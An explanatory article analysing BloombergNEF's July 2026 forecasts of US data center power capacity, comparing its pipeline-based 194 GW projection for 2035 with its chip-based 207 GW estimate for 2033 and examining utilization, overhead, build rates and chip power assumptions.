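# BloombergNEF's July 2026 Chip-Based Model of US Data Center Power Demand

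## What do these forecasts measure, and who makes them?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The industry measures a data center's size by how much electric power it can draw. Power matters even more now that so much of the construction is for artificial intelligence. AI servers, which are computers built around chips designed to train or run AI models, need a lot of power, and a site can't open without it. Utilities, grid operators and investors want to know how much data center capacity the United States will have in five or ten years, and several research firms sell forecasts of it.

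One of those firms, BloombergNEF (BNEF), published two estimates of US data center power demand on July 21, 2026. BNEF builds its base forecast from the projects it tracks and the rate at which developers completed earlier ones. That forecast puts demand at 118 gigawatts (GW) in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Its chip-based model, which starts from expected sales of AI chips and assumes that nothing else limits growth, gives 207 GW by 2033.

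The base forecast of 118 GW is for 2030 and the chip-based forecast of 207 GW is for 2033, so part of the 89 GW difference comes from three more years of construction. BNEF puts the gap between the two models in 2033 at 63 GW. The models also count somewhat different things. The base forecast covers every kind of data center standing in a given year, while the chip-based forecast covers only AI server capacity added from 2023 onward.

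### BNEF and its July 2026 publication

BloombergNEF is part of Bloomberg LP, the financial data and news company, and has studied the energy transition for more than 20 years. Its customers are commodity traders, corporate strategists, and people in finance and policy. It has more than 300 analysts, according to *Clarity in a complex transition*, a BloombergNEF page for prospective clients. Most of its research is for subscribers, on the web or through Bloomberg's data service, but it releases some reports to the public.

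The July forecast is only partly public. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) is a short public summary with the headline figures for both models, a split by type of developer and some numbers on gas plants. Only clients can read the full report, but journalists have quoted from it and interviewed its analysts, and some of the most useful figures come from their articles. The summary doesn't give the capacity already installed at the end of 2025, but the trade news site Utility Dive (2026) took a figure of a little over 47 GW from the client report. The summary also doesn't give data centers' share of US electricity for any year. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* puts their share of consumption at 5.9% "today" and about 20% in 2035, and Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20%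 of US power by 2035* (2026) adds a figure of around 12% for 2030.

BNEF's public summary does not explain how 194 GW converts to 20%, and understanding the conversion requires a few definitions.

### Power, energy and capacity

A gigawatt is one billion watts of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025), a Bloomberg story about an earlier BNEF forecast, equates it to roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, or the needs of about 750,000 US homes. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy, equal to one gigawatt for 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 TWh a year. Electricity statistics and bills are mostly given in units of energy, but forecasts of data center construction mostly use power because a developer has to secure enough supply for the site's busiest moment.

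No data center draws its maximum power all year. Some servers sit idle, operators keep spare capacity in case equipment fails, cooling systems work hardest on hot afternoons, and a new building can take months or years to fill with machines. A figure in gigawatts can therefore refer to either installed capacity, which is the most power that completed data centers are built to draw, or average draw, which is the average power they use over the year. Utilization is average draw divided by installed capacity.

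BNEF's April 2025 forecast gave figures for both capacity and energy use. In *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha put US data center "power demand" at almost 35 GW for 2024 and average consumption at 16 gigawatt-hours per hour, or an average draw of 16 GW, which implies a utilization of about 46%. For 2035 they expected 78 GW and an average draw of 49 GW, or 63% utilization. Energy use would therefore roughly triple while capacity little more than doubled.

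A power figure also depends on where in the building it is measured. The computing equipment (the "IT load") uses the most power, but a data center also runs cooling, lights and backup systems, and loses some power converting grid voltage to what chips need. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the facility divided by the power reaching the computing equipment. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 100 megawatts of computers needs 130 megawatts from outside.

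BNEF's public summary does not specify whether its gigawatt figures include overhead. They may count only computing equipment, since a chart of the pipeline in *Power for AI* is labeled "IT load", and a caption in *AI and the Power Grid*, the public summary of BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast, refers to "IT power capacity". This is weak evidence about the July totals, because each label belongs to a single chart in an older publication. If the 47 GW does cover only computing equipment, whole facilities could draw 61 GW at a PUE of 1.3, and the 194 GW for 2035 would become 252 GW.

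This may be one reason other firms' current figures differ so much from BNEF's. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025, more than a third above BNEF's figure for the end of that year. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining sites, which would also raise its total.

BNEF and journalists use the terms for capacity, power and energy inconsistently. In the July summary BNEF calls its 118 GW and 194 GW "installed" capacity. In December it had called the equivalent figure, 106 GW in 2035, "power demand". BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a free report from November, applies "power demand" to 2,354 TWh of worldwide consumption in 2035, which is energy, not power. Utility Dive describes BNEF's estimate for Texas at the end of 2025 as 7.4 GW of "capacity" and, in the next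 sentence, the actual outcome as 8.9 GW of "demand". Tom's Hardware calls the 194 GW "usage" in its headline.

Confusing installed capacity with average power use is mostly harmless, since everyone copies the same numbers, but it causes errors when someone multiplies gigawatts by hours to estimate annual consumption. Data centers that actually used 194 GW around the clock would consume 1,700 TWh a year, about 40% of US electricity consumption in 2025. In the BNEF figures below, gigawatts mean installed capacity unless the text specifies an average.

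### What 47 GW and 5.9% imply

With those definitions, the published numbers are enough to work out the utilization behind BNEF's forecast. The missing ingredient is total US consumption, and for that there is an official figure. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the federal agency for energy statistics, and EIA's *Electricity explained Use of electricity* puts the 2025 total at 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours, or 4,200 TWh. That covers retail sales plus electricity that factories and businesses generate and use themselves, so a data center with its own gas plant belongs in it too. The calculation then runs:

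- Running flat out all year, 47 GW would use 47 × 8.76 = 412 TWh.
- A 5.9% share of 4,200 TWh is 248 TWh.
- Utilization is 248 ÷ 412, or about 60%, which is an average draw of 28 GW.

This is close to BNEF's own figure. TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* reported that BNEF, in its December 2025 forecast, expected utilization to rise from 59% to 69% by 2035.

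The match is slightly closer than the data justify. Capacity grew from roughly 35 GW to 47 GW during 2025, and dividing by the year's average of about 41 GW gives 69%, though BNEF may itself divide by the year-end figure. The 5.9% could also be a share of electricity generated, which is larger than consumption because some is lost on the way to customers. Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record 4430 TWh 2025 says EIA* (2026) gives the official total for generation, and using it raises the answer from 60% to 63%. But if the 47 GW leaves out cooling and losses while the 5.9% includes them, the buildings are running at only about 46% of the power they could draw. So 60% is a good conversion factor between BNEF's capacity figures and its shares, but a rougher guide to how heavily the machines are used.

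BNEF's estimate of data centers' share of US electricity demand rose from 3.5% in April 2025 to 5.9% in July 2026. Capacity grew by about a third between the two forecasts' starting points, 2024 and the end of 2025, which alone would have raised the share to only about 4.7%. The rest of the increase comes from a rise in utilization from 46% to 60%. Some of that rise is probably real, since AI work tends to keep machines busy, but a 14-point change in so short a time looks more like BNEF revising its estimate.

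### What 194 GW and 20% imply

The same conversion works for future years, where the unknown is total US electricity use. At 60% utilization, the three published shares give the following totals.

| Year | Installed capacity | Energy at 60% utilization | Share of US electricity | Implied US total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 47 GW | 247 TWh | 5.9% | 4,190 TWh |
| 2030 | 118 GW | 620 TWh | 12% | 5,170 TWh |
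| 2035 | 194 GW | 1,020 TWh | 20% | 5,100 TWh |

The total in the 2035 row looks sensible, but it leaves little room for growth outside data centers. At 5,100 TWh, it is 21% above 2025, or growth of about 2% a year, which matches the average EIA projects in its baseline case for 2025 through 2050. But data centers would account for some 770 TWh of the 900 TWh increase, so everything else in the country, including homes, offices, factories and vehicles, would use only 3% more electricity in 2035 than in 2025.

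BNEF probably does not expect that. Its April 2025 figures for 2035 (an average draw of 49 GW and a share of 8.6%) imply that the US would use about 4,990 TWh that year, including some 4,560 TWh outside data centers. If BNEF has kept that remainder roughly the same, data centers would have to use a quarter as much, or 1,140 TWh, to reach 20% of the total. At 194 GW, they would use that much at 67% utilization, very near the 69% in TechCrunch's account. At 69% utilization and a 20% share, data centers would use about 1,170 TWh in 2035 and the country nearly 5,900 TWh, so national electricity use would grow 3.4% a year.

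So the 20% share is compatible with a US total of 5,100 to 5,900 TWh, and the upper part of that range fits BNEF's other numbers better. Across that range, data centers would use more than four times as much electricity as in 2025.

BNEF probably assumes lower utilization for 2030, because the 2030 row would otherwise imply that total US electricity consumption rises by almost a quarter in five years and then falls. If US consumption grows at 2% a year until 2030, data centers' 12% share would be about 556 TWh, and their 118 GW of capacity would run at 54% utilization. This would make sense for a fleet in which more than half the capacity is under five years old. Buildings that open in the autumn add their full capacity to the year-end count but only a few months of consumption to the year's total, and large new sites do not always start smoothly. According to Latitude Media, BNEF observed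 that two big gas-powered AI campuses, Stargate Abilene and Colossus 1, reported performance problems after they switched on. Rounding also matters, since "around 12%" could be 11.5% or 12.5%.

National shares also average together regions that differ widely. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, reports that data centers would use 34% of the electricity in PJM and 22% in ERCOT in 2035. PJM is the 13-state grid that includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, and ERCOT is the grid that serves most of Texas.

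### Who builds the capacity

BloombergNEF divides the builders into two groups. The hyperscalers are the four technology companies with the largest fleets, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services, and BloombergNEF expects them to have 57 GW in 2035. It expects the other 138 GW to come from everyone else, ranging from established landlords who rent space to several tenants to companies building their first data center (the two figures add up to 1 GW more than the 194 GW total because of rounding). The base forecast draws on the pipeline, which is all the projects that either group has announced or started but not finished. The pipeline grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026.

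## How is BloombergNEF's base forecast built?

BNEF starts with a list of data center projects, estimates when each would open, marks the total down for projects that developers will never finish, and adds what remains to the capacity already running. It has not published the full recipe, but its summaries, podcasts and interviews describe most of the pieces. Together they suggest a formula like this:

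*capacity in a given year = capacity installed today + the sum of (project size × build rate) for every project expected to open by then*

The build rate is the share of planned capacity that developers have completed in the past. A real model would have more terms, such as one for the capacity lost when old data centers close. BNEF doesn't disclose whether it subtracts that capacity.

### The list of projects

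BloombergNEF keeps a global database of individual data centers, with the capacity, owner and status of each. It added nearly 150 US projects to it in the year to December 2025. Status matters most for the forecast. Utility Dive, describing a map in BNEF's December 2025 outlook, lists three categories: under construction, committed and early-stage. BNEF does not publicly define the last two. In the industry, "committed" usually means that a developer has secured the land and power or has decided to invest, while an early-stage project may have little more than a site and a request to the local utility.

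Projects under construction are the easiest to count because analysts can check them against permits and satellite images. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, put US capacity under construction at 15.9 GW at the end of September 2025, out of 23.1 GW worldwide. BNEF expects projects at this stage to open within about three years. Reported construction starts fell 16% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, but Arnold thought the most likely explanation was late reporting.

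Those construction figures cover IT capacity, without overhead. In *New Data Center Hotspots Are Emerging*, the same analyst, Arnold, put the IT capacity of working US data centers at 29.9 GW, while BNEF gives 47 GW for installed capacity at the end of 2025. The article seems to date from 2025, when installed capacity was between 35 and 47 GW, so the ratio of installed capacity to IT capacity is 1.2 to 1.6. A normal allowance for cooling and power losses falls in that range. This suggests that the headline forecasts include overhead, and it is stronger evidence than the old chart labels, which suggest that they leave it out. However, the two counts could also cover different sets of buildings.

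Most of the pipeline is much less certain than projects under construction. At a briefing the day after the forecast came out, BNEF's analysts said that most of the new project capacity was at an early stage, with few details available, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. Some of the pipeline may also be duplicates, since developers commonly "shop around" one project to several neighboring jurisdictions, Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive. Tracking named projects should catch more of these duplicates than a utility's list of power requests, but it will miss some when the developer is anonymous.

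### From start date to opening date

BNEF divides development into construction and an earlier preconstruction stage, when a developer secures land, power and permits. In July 2026 it published separate average times for hyperscalers and everyone else. It gave only the total and preconstruction times for each group, so the construction times in the July rows below are the difference between the two.

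| Average time, in years | Preconstruction | Construction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers (July 2026) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Other developers (July 2026) | 5.7 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| All developers (April 2025) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Hyperscalers finish 3.1 years sooner, and 2.7 of those years are saved before construction starts. After that, the type of developer makes only about five months' difference.

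At average speed, a project that Microsoft announces and begins work on in mid-2026 would start construction in mid-2029 and open in autumn 2031. The same project from a developer outside the big four would start construction in early 2032 and open near the end of 2034. Neither would count toward the 2030 forecast. To open by the end of 2030 at average speed, a hyperscaler had to begin work by about September 2025 and another developer by about August 2022.

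This is why early-stage projects mostly affect the tail end of the forecast, according to BNEF's December report, quoted in *Data center power demand to triple by 2035* (Gülen, 2025). But this is hard to reconcile with the July revision, in which BNEF raised its 2030 figure by about 40 GW in seven months and gave growth in the pipeline as the biggest reason. At average speeds, projects that began in those seven months would add almost nothing to the 2030 figure.

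Many of the newly listed projects were probably well into development when BNEF first learned of them, since developers often don't disclose a site until they have secured the land and power. Large campuses also open in phases, so the first buildings can be running years before the last. BNEF may also use developers' own target dates for some projects instead of its averages. It has not said which dates take priority, and that choice could affect the 2030 figure more than any other.

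### Build rates, and what BNEF leaves unpublished

In the last step, BNEF estimates how much of the list will be finished. It applies historic build rates, according to Latitude Media, but the rates are not public. BNEF also has not said how many years of history they cover or whether they differ by region, type of developer or project stage. They presumably differ by stage, because a half-finished building is more likely to be completed than an early-stage proposal.

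BNEF also hasn't explained how it treats projects that nobody has announced yet. This hardly matters for 2030 but could matter a lot for 2035, because a hyperscaler working at average speed could begin a project as late as September 2030 and still finish in time. The cutoff for other developers is around August 2027. A forecast that counted only projects already announced would therefore miss several years of hyperscaler projects.

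BNEF's worldwide energy forecast, the New Energy Outlook, deals with the same problem by changing methods partway through. In BloombergNEF's podcast *AI Data Centers* (2025), Ian Berryman, the firm's head of energy systems modeling, explained that the forecast uses databases of known projects for the first few years, then gradually shifts to a model. For data centers, Kou and Limandibhratha write, the long-term outlook is based on how much data people will use and how much energy it takes to process, store and move it. The US forecast may make a similar switch before 2035, or it may use project data throughout.

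Grid limits seem to affect the forecast only indirectly, through past delays and failures. BNEF separately calculates how much on-site gas developers would need to reach the forecast, which would make little sense if grid limits already capped it.

### An invented example

Suppose the US pipeline consisted of three projects in July 2026. The projects and build rates below are made up, and only the development times are BNEF's.

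| Project | Developer | Stage | Size | Expected opening | Build rate | Capacity counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Hyperscaler | Under construction since January 2026 | 500 MW | April 2028 | 90% | 450 MW |
| B | Other | Committed, begun January 2024 | 1,000 MW | May 2032 | 60% | 600 MW |
| C | Other | Early-stage, begun July 2026 | 2,000 MW | November 2034 | 25% | 500 MW |

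Developers have announced 3,500 MW. The forecast would add 450 MW by the end of 2030, all of it from Project A, and 1,550 MW by the end of 2035.

If a hyperscaler bought Project B and finished it on a hyperscaler's schedule, the project would open in April 2029. The 2030 figure would rise from 450 to 1,050 MW, and the 2035 figure would stay the same. (A higher build rate for hyperscalers would raise both figures.) If instead the build rate for early-stage projects were 10%, the 2030 figure wouldn't change, and the 2035 figure would fall to 1,250 MW.

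The real forecast should behave similarly, with timing errors mostly affecting 2030 and errors in the build rate for early-stage projects mostly affecting 2035. Single projects can also change the total noticeably. Limandibhratha told Utility Dive (2026) that the pipeline has more than 70 gigawatt-size projects, some as large as 10 GW. At a 60% build rate, one 10 GW campus would add 6 GW to the forecast, though the campus will either be built, perhaps at a smaller size, or not be built.

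### The results, by developer and by workload

Applying the method to the real pipeline gives 118 GW for 2030 and 194 GW for 2035. From 47 GW at the end of 2025, developers would add an average of 14 GW a year through 2030 and 15 GW a year from then until 2035. BNEF's count rose by about 12 GW between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If those two figures are comparable, the total would quadruple by 2035 with annual additions only modestly larger than last year's.

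BloombergNEF expects most of the growth to come from developers other than the big four hyperscalers. It forecasts that hyperscaler capacity will triple over the decade to 57 GW, while other developers' capacity will nearly quintuple to 138 GW. These figures imply that hyperscalers have about 19 GW now and the others about 28 GW, which adds up to the 47 GW total. Other developers would build roughly 110 of the next 147 GW, and the hyperscalers' share of US capacity would fall from about 40% to 29%.

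BNEF groups sites by who develops them, which is not always who uses them. Its four hyperscalers exclude Oracle, which backs the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The four also lease a lot of computing capacity from other companies, so the 138 GW probably includes many buildings that will run Microsoft's or Meta's software.

Sources differ on AI's share of the US total. BNEF writes in its summary that AI training and inference (running a trained model for its users) take "more than half" of US capacity. Tom's Hardware reports "nearly half" of projected capacity, and ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* gives "about half". The simplest explanation is that the true figure is close to 50% and each writer rounded it differently. The figures may also be for different years, since BNEF gives no date for its own, or one may be a share of capacity and another a share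 of energy. AI servers run at higher utilization than most others, so AI could have 48% of the capacity and still use more than half the electricity. The public figures don't show which explanation is right, but they all imply roughly 97 GW for AI in 2035.

The categories are a bigger problem than the rounding. BNEF ranks colocation second, after AI, but colocation is the business of renting out space and power for other companies' computers, which may well be running AI. Some of the colocation capacity is probably AI capacity whose tenant BNEF doesn't know yet, so AI's real share is probably well above half. In the December outlook, as Energy Connects reported, AI was to reach close to 40% of capacity by 2035, or about 42 of 106 GW, which left 64 GW for everything else. The July forecast gives AI half of 194 GW, which leaves 97 GW. If none of that 97 GW were for AI, BNEF would have raised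 its forecast for ordinary computing by half in seven months, during a construction boom that nearly everyone attributes to AI.

### Are the build rates too generous?

The assumption that past build rates will continue is the weakest part of the method. Mark Daly, BNEF's head of technology and innovation and a co-author of the forecast, acknowledged to Latitude Media that the rates could be "too generous". Developers now compete harder for workers and electrical equipment, wait longer for grid connections and face opposition from voters in both parties. Many have also never built a data center.

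Historic success rates also have statistical problems. A project has to be several years old before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so the rates mostly describe the far smaller sites from before the boom. Databases tend to miss old proposals that were quietly abandoned, which makes the past success rate look higher than it was.

The published totals suggest that BNEF's assumed completion rates are high. Its pipeline grew by 101 GW between December and July, and its 2035 forecast grew by 88 GW. If the new projects explained the whole increase, BNEF would be expecting 87% of their capacity to be built. The true rate must be lower, because capacity at the end of 2025 was 6 or 7 GW above BNEF's forecast, which raised the starting point, and shorter development times would bring some older projects into the forecast period. Developers also completed some sites between December and July,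 so more than 101 GW of new projects entered the pipeline. Adjusting for the starting point and about 7 GW of completions gives roughly 75%, which still looks optimistic for mostly early-stage projects. An allowance for unannounced projects would lower the rate further.

After the utility Ohio Power began requiring large customers to make financial commitments, its list of requested demand shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's November report on grid policy. About 43% of the requested demand remained, and making a financial commitment is much easier than building a data center. Utility queues probably contain more duplicates and projects unlikely to be built than BNEF's tracker does, so this is a pessimistic benchmark, but 43% is still far below 75%.

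Daly responded to the doubts by saying that "developers want these projects built," which he gave as the reason so much capital has flowed in. By Arnold's figures, the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators are investing close to $750 billion worldwide in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. But much of that money pays for chips, and most of the forecast growth comes from companies other than the four that spend the most.

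The hyperscalers' money reaches those other companies through leases, because a developer with a signed tenant can borrow against the rent. In the six months to March 2026, BNEF tracked leases potentially worth more than $100 billion between hyperscalers and "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted slightly under $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed across the industry between January and October 2026. These leases are strong evidence that projects with tenants will get built, but they provide little evidence about early-stage projects without tenants. Most of the neocloud contracts also last only five years, much less than the life of a data center.

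BNEF also says development times are getting shorter, which would help more projects finish by 2035, but its public figures don't show this very clearly. Weighting the July averages by the four hyperscalers' 42% share of US capacity in April 2025 gives 7.1 years for the whole industry, compared with 7.2 years in the 2025 estimate. Preconstruction is slightly shorter and construction slightly longer. The client report may have a proper time series, but averages like these can mislead during a boom because only the quickest of the recent projects have had time to finish.

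Recent construction data are more useful, but they are mixed. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated early in 2026 that 30% to 50% of the AI data centers planned for the US that year would be delayed or canceled. TechSpot (2026) reports the underlying figures: developers had scheduled at least 16 GW to open by the end of the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a similar worldwide estimate from Sightline.

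SemiAnalysis disputes the popular version of this claim. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace it to an April Bloomberg article that other outlets then restated more strongly, and they recommend checking each site's filings instead. The phrase "delayed or canceled" also combines two very different outcomes. A site delayed from 2026 to 2027 still counts in full toward 2030, and outright cancellations look rarer. BNEF's analysts had counted 20 in the US by late July, according to Inside Climate News, while far more projects were still moving ahead.

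Readers can check the 2030 figure without knowing the build rates by calculating how much construction has to start. The forecast requires 71 GW of new capacity by the end of 2030. The 15.9 GW of IT capacity under construction in September 2025 comes to about 21 GW with a 30% allowance for overhead. Developers would have to break ground on the other 50 GW by about mid-2028, or 18 GW a year.

In the third quarter of 2025, by Arnold's count, 3.8 GW of IT capacity entered construction. If that is a worldwide figure, and the US had the same share of new starts as of all construction, the US pace was about 14 GW a year including overhead. Starts would need to run about a third faster than that. (If BNEF's headline figures exclude overhead, they would need to nearly double.)

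Construction does seem to have sped up. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that US hyperscalers are starting more construction than ever, and that 40 campuses worldwide, most of them more than half finished, will deliver over 24 GW in 2027. If the US has its usual 70% or so of that, those campuses alone would supply about 17 GW in one year, more than the 14 GW a year that BNEF's forecast requires. SemiAnalysis sells this data and is openly bullish, but it is hard to exaggerate buildings that far along. BNEF's forecast for the end of 2025 was also too low, whereas overly generous build rates would have made it too high.

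Daly's worry looks manageable for 2030. The 2035 figure is more exposed because it depends on early-stage projects, mostly from developers outside the big four, and on approvals that state governments have started to withhold. Texas, New York and Pennsylvania have all moved to slow or pause new projects, and Texas alone has around 20% of the US pipeline, according to BloombergNEF's *States Put Data Centers on Pause*. If developers complete 10% less new capacity than BNEF assumes, the 2035 total falls by about 15 GW, to 179 GW. They would have to complete 60% less for the total to fall to December's 106 GW.

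## How does the chip-based model reach 207 GW?

BNEF's second model starts from AI chips instead of the list of projects. It estimates how many chips manufacturers will sell and how much power those chips will need, then calculates the data center capacity required to run them. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and earns nothing until it has power, so a company that buys one has a strong reason to find somewhere to run it. Chip sales are also easier to track than early-stage construction projects because a few companies account for most sales.

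US estimates vary widely partly because forecasters use different methods. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) contrasts counting hardware shipments with counting requests for grid connections, which leads to overestimates. BNEF's chip-based figure is still higher than its base forecast, because the base forecast already discounts projects to account for past failures, while the chip-based model assumes that every chip will be installed in a data center.

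### What BNEF has published

The model's input is an outlook for AI chip sales from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm for investors. Only subscribers to the Bloomberg Terminal, the company's financial data service, can open it. BNEF's public summary doesn't give the outlook's revenue or unit figures, or the split between Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves.

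From that outlook, BloombergNEF calculates that the world could add up to 325 GW of data center capacity for AI servers between 2023 and 2033 "if there were no other constraints". It expects 207 GW of this to go to the US.

Dividing 207 by 325 gives 63.7%, which matches the 64% that Tom's Hardware and ITdaily give as the US share of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power. The reported share is therefore the same result in another form, so it doesn't independently confirm the 207 GW.

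The 325 GW averages about 30 GW a year over the eleven years from 2023 through 2033. All the world's data centers had 84 GW of capacity in 2025, according to the BNEF data in City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. In the chip-based model, AI servers alone add nearly four times that, although some of those servers were already running by 2025.

BNEF presents the result as an upper bound on how much the pipeline could grow. Chips are the only limit left in the model. Latitude Media reports that BNEF found more than enough chip manufacturing underway to meet demand, and Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) also concludes from the client report that BNEF doesn't see chip supply as a bottleneck.

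### From chips to gigawatts

BNEF has not published its formula, but a model of this kind needs roughly the following terms:

*US capacity = (chips sold − chips retired) × power per chip × allowance for the rest of the server and the network × building overhead × US share*

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's government-funded *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* builds up the national total in similar steps. It starts with the average power of the equipment, then adds storage, networking and the building's infrastructure.

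The table below uses one million Nvidia B200 chips as an example. Nvidia rates the B200, one of its main AI chips of 2025, at about 1,000 watts. It rates the DGX B200, a server with eight of these chips, at up to 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.79 kilowatts per chip. The extra power runs the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The table's 10% for switches and storage outside the server and its PUE of 1.3 are assumptions.

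| Step | Value in this example | Running total for one million chips | Has BNEF disclosed its own value? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power per chip | 1,000 watts | 1.00 GW | No |
| Rest of the server | × 1.79 | 1.79 GW | No |
| Outside network and storage | × 1.1 | 1.97 GW | No |
| Building overhead | × 1.3 | 2.56 GW | No |
| Retired chips | None | 2.56 GW | No |
| US share | × 64% | 1.63 GW | Yes |

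A million of these chips would need about 2.6 GW of data center capacity, more than two and a half times their own rating. At that rate, 325 GW would power 127 million chips. BNEF has not disclosed how many chips its model contains, so outsiders cannot check its count against manufacturers' plans.

Whether BNEF's 325 GW includes overhead could make a large difference. If it covers only computing equipment, it would be enough for 165 million B200s, and at a PUE of 1.3 the data centers would need 423 GW in total, including 269 GW in the US. BNEF's headline totals for existing US capacity seem to include overhead, and the chip-based figures presumably do too if BNEF wanted to compare its two models fairly.

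The example also uses the server's maximum power, which is normally the right choice for estimating capacity. But some operators install more servers than the maximum ratings would allow, because they expect that the servers won't all peak at once. A model built on maximum ratings would overstate the capacity those operators need.

Power per chip also changes from one generation to the next. Nvidia's earlier H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, and the eight-chip server built around it draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. The B200 server needs 40% more per chip. A model that runs to 2033 has to include a power figure for chips that nobody has designed yet. If the average chip needed 2.3 kilowatts of data center capacity instead of 2.56, the same number of chips would need 10% less capacity, a difference of 21 GW in the US.

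A careful model would also need a separate power figure for each type of AI chip, rather than applying a flagship chip's power to all of them. The consulting firm Deloitte, in its 2026 semiconductor industry outlook, expects sales of fewer than 20 million generative AI chips that year. If all 20 million were B200s, they would need 51 GW. BNEF's world total grew 20% in 2025, according to City AM, which means that data centers of every kind added about 14 GW that year. Either the real number of AI chips is far below 20 million, or many of them use much less power than a B200.

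### From dollars to chips

Chip forecasts often give revenue, so a modeler may first have to convert revenue into a number of chips. At an assumed average price of $35,000, $100 billion buys 2.9 million chips. If each chip needs 2.56 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, together they need 7.3 GW.

For 2025, this conversion is probably a bit high but not wildly wrong. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a chip research firm's market summary from January, put 2025 sales of AI processors and accelerators at $220 billion, which converts to 16 GW of new capacity. The world's data centers grew by about 14 GW that year, and not all of that growth was for AI. Part of the gap is because chips sold late in the year would not have been running until 2026, and because the TechInsights total includes some processors that aren't accelerators.

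At the same rate, 325 GW would correspond to about $4.5 trillion of chip sales, or an average of $400 billion a year from 2023 through 2033.

The conversion rate won't stay the same for a decade, though. TechInsights expects the market to pass $800 billion in 2030, with revenue growing 35% a year and the number of chips only 18%. Five years at those rates would multiply revenue by 4.5 and the number of chips by 2.3, so the average price would roughly double. A model with a fixed number of watts per dollar would show almost twice as much growth in power as one with a fixed number of watts per chip. Actual growth probably falls between the two, because more expensive chips also tend to draw more power.

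Falling prices cause the opposite problem. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 19% for 2027, to $627 billion, and by 41% for 2029, to $796 billion. Most of the reduction came from lower prices rather than fewer chips. If a modeler converted those dollars to power at a fixed rate, the estimate of 2029 power demand would also fall by 41%, even though many of the same chips would still need electricity.

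SemiAnalysis also cut its power forecast by about a third. It attributed 60% of the reduction for 2030 to "flatter wattage roadmaps", meaning it now expects future chips to draw less power than it had assumed. Power per chip therefore mattered more than the number of chips, and it is one of the values BNEF hasn't disclosed. Cutting BNEF's entire US figure by a third would bring it to 138 GW, but a similar revision would have a smaller effect because SemiAnalysis left its 2026 estimates almost unchanged and some of BNEF's total is already in place. BNEF published its model four months before this revision, and the next edition could change a lot if Bloomberg Intelligence comes to a similar view.

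Custom chips make the conversion harder. Meta, Google and Amazon all have their own designs, and Deloitte notes that sales figures for these chips are not all public. A company that designs a chip for its own data centers avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit margin, so $1 billion of custom chips probably needs more power than $1 billion of Nvidia chips. In January, TechInsights raised its forecast for custom chips because Google and Amazon were planning to expand. If Bloomberg Intelligence expects a similar shift toward custom chips, BNEF would need separate watts-per-dollar figures for custom and Nvidia chips.

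Even with a perfect conversion, the result would depend on the sales forecast. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia expected the market for AI data center chips to grow from $207 billion that year to $286 billion in 2030. That is little more than a third of the TechInsights forecast for 2030, published five months later. The two forecasts can be compared over BNEF's period by assuming that sales grow smoothly between the published years and stay flat from 2030 through 2033. At 7.3 GW per $100 billion, chips sold from 2025 on would need about 170 GW worldwide under Omdia's forecast and 380 GW under TechInsights'. With a 64% share, the US would account for 108 GW or 243 GW, respectively.

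Omdia's forecast now looks far too low, because SemiAnalysis, even after its cuts, expects more than twice as much revenue in 2027 as Omdia expected in 2030. BNEF's 325 GW is in the upper half of the range, which seems reasonable for a model from mid-2026. The comparison mainly shows that the input can go out of date quickly.

### Why chip lifetime matters

Operators eventually replace their chips, and a new chip that uses an old one's space and power supply doesn't require a new building. The capacity needed in 2033 therefore depends on how many chips are still running then, not on the total sold since 2023.

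Suppose manufacturers shipped 30 GW of AI servers every year from 2023 through 2033, for a total of 330 GW. If each server lasted five years, only those shipped from 2029 on would still be running at the end of 2033, and they would need 150 GW.

Growth in sales weakens this effect because more of the chips are then recent. If the number of chips grew 18% a year, as TechInsights expects, and power per chip rose 6% a year, shipments measured in gigawatts would grow 25% a year. The table shows how much of a 207 GW total would still be running at the end of 2033, assuming BNEF's figure simply adds up everything shipped to the US.

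| Chip life | Still running if shipments are flat | Still running if shipments grow 25% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 75 GW | 134 GW |
| 5 years | 94 GW | 152 GW |
| 6 years | 113 GW | 167 GW |
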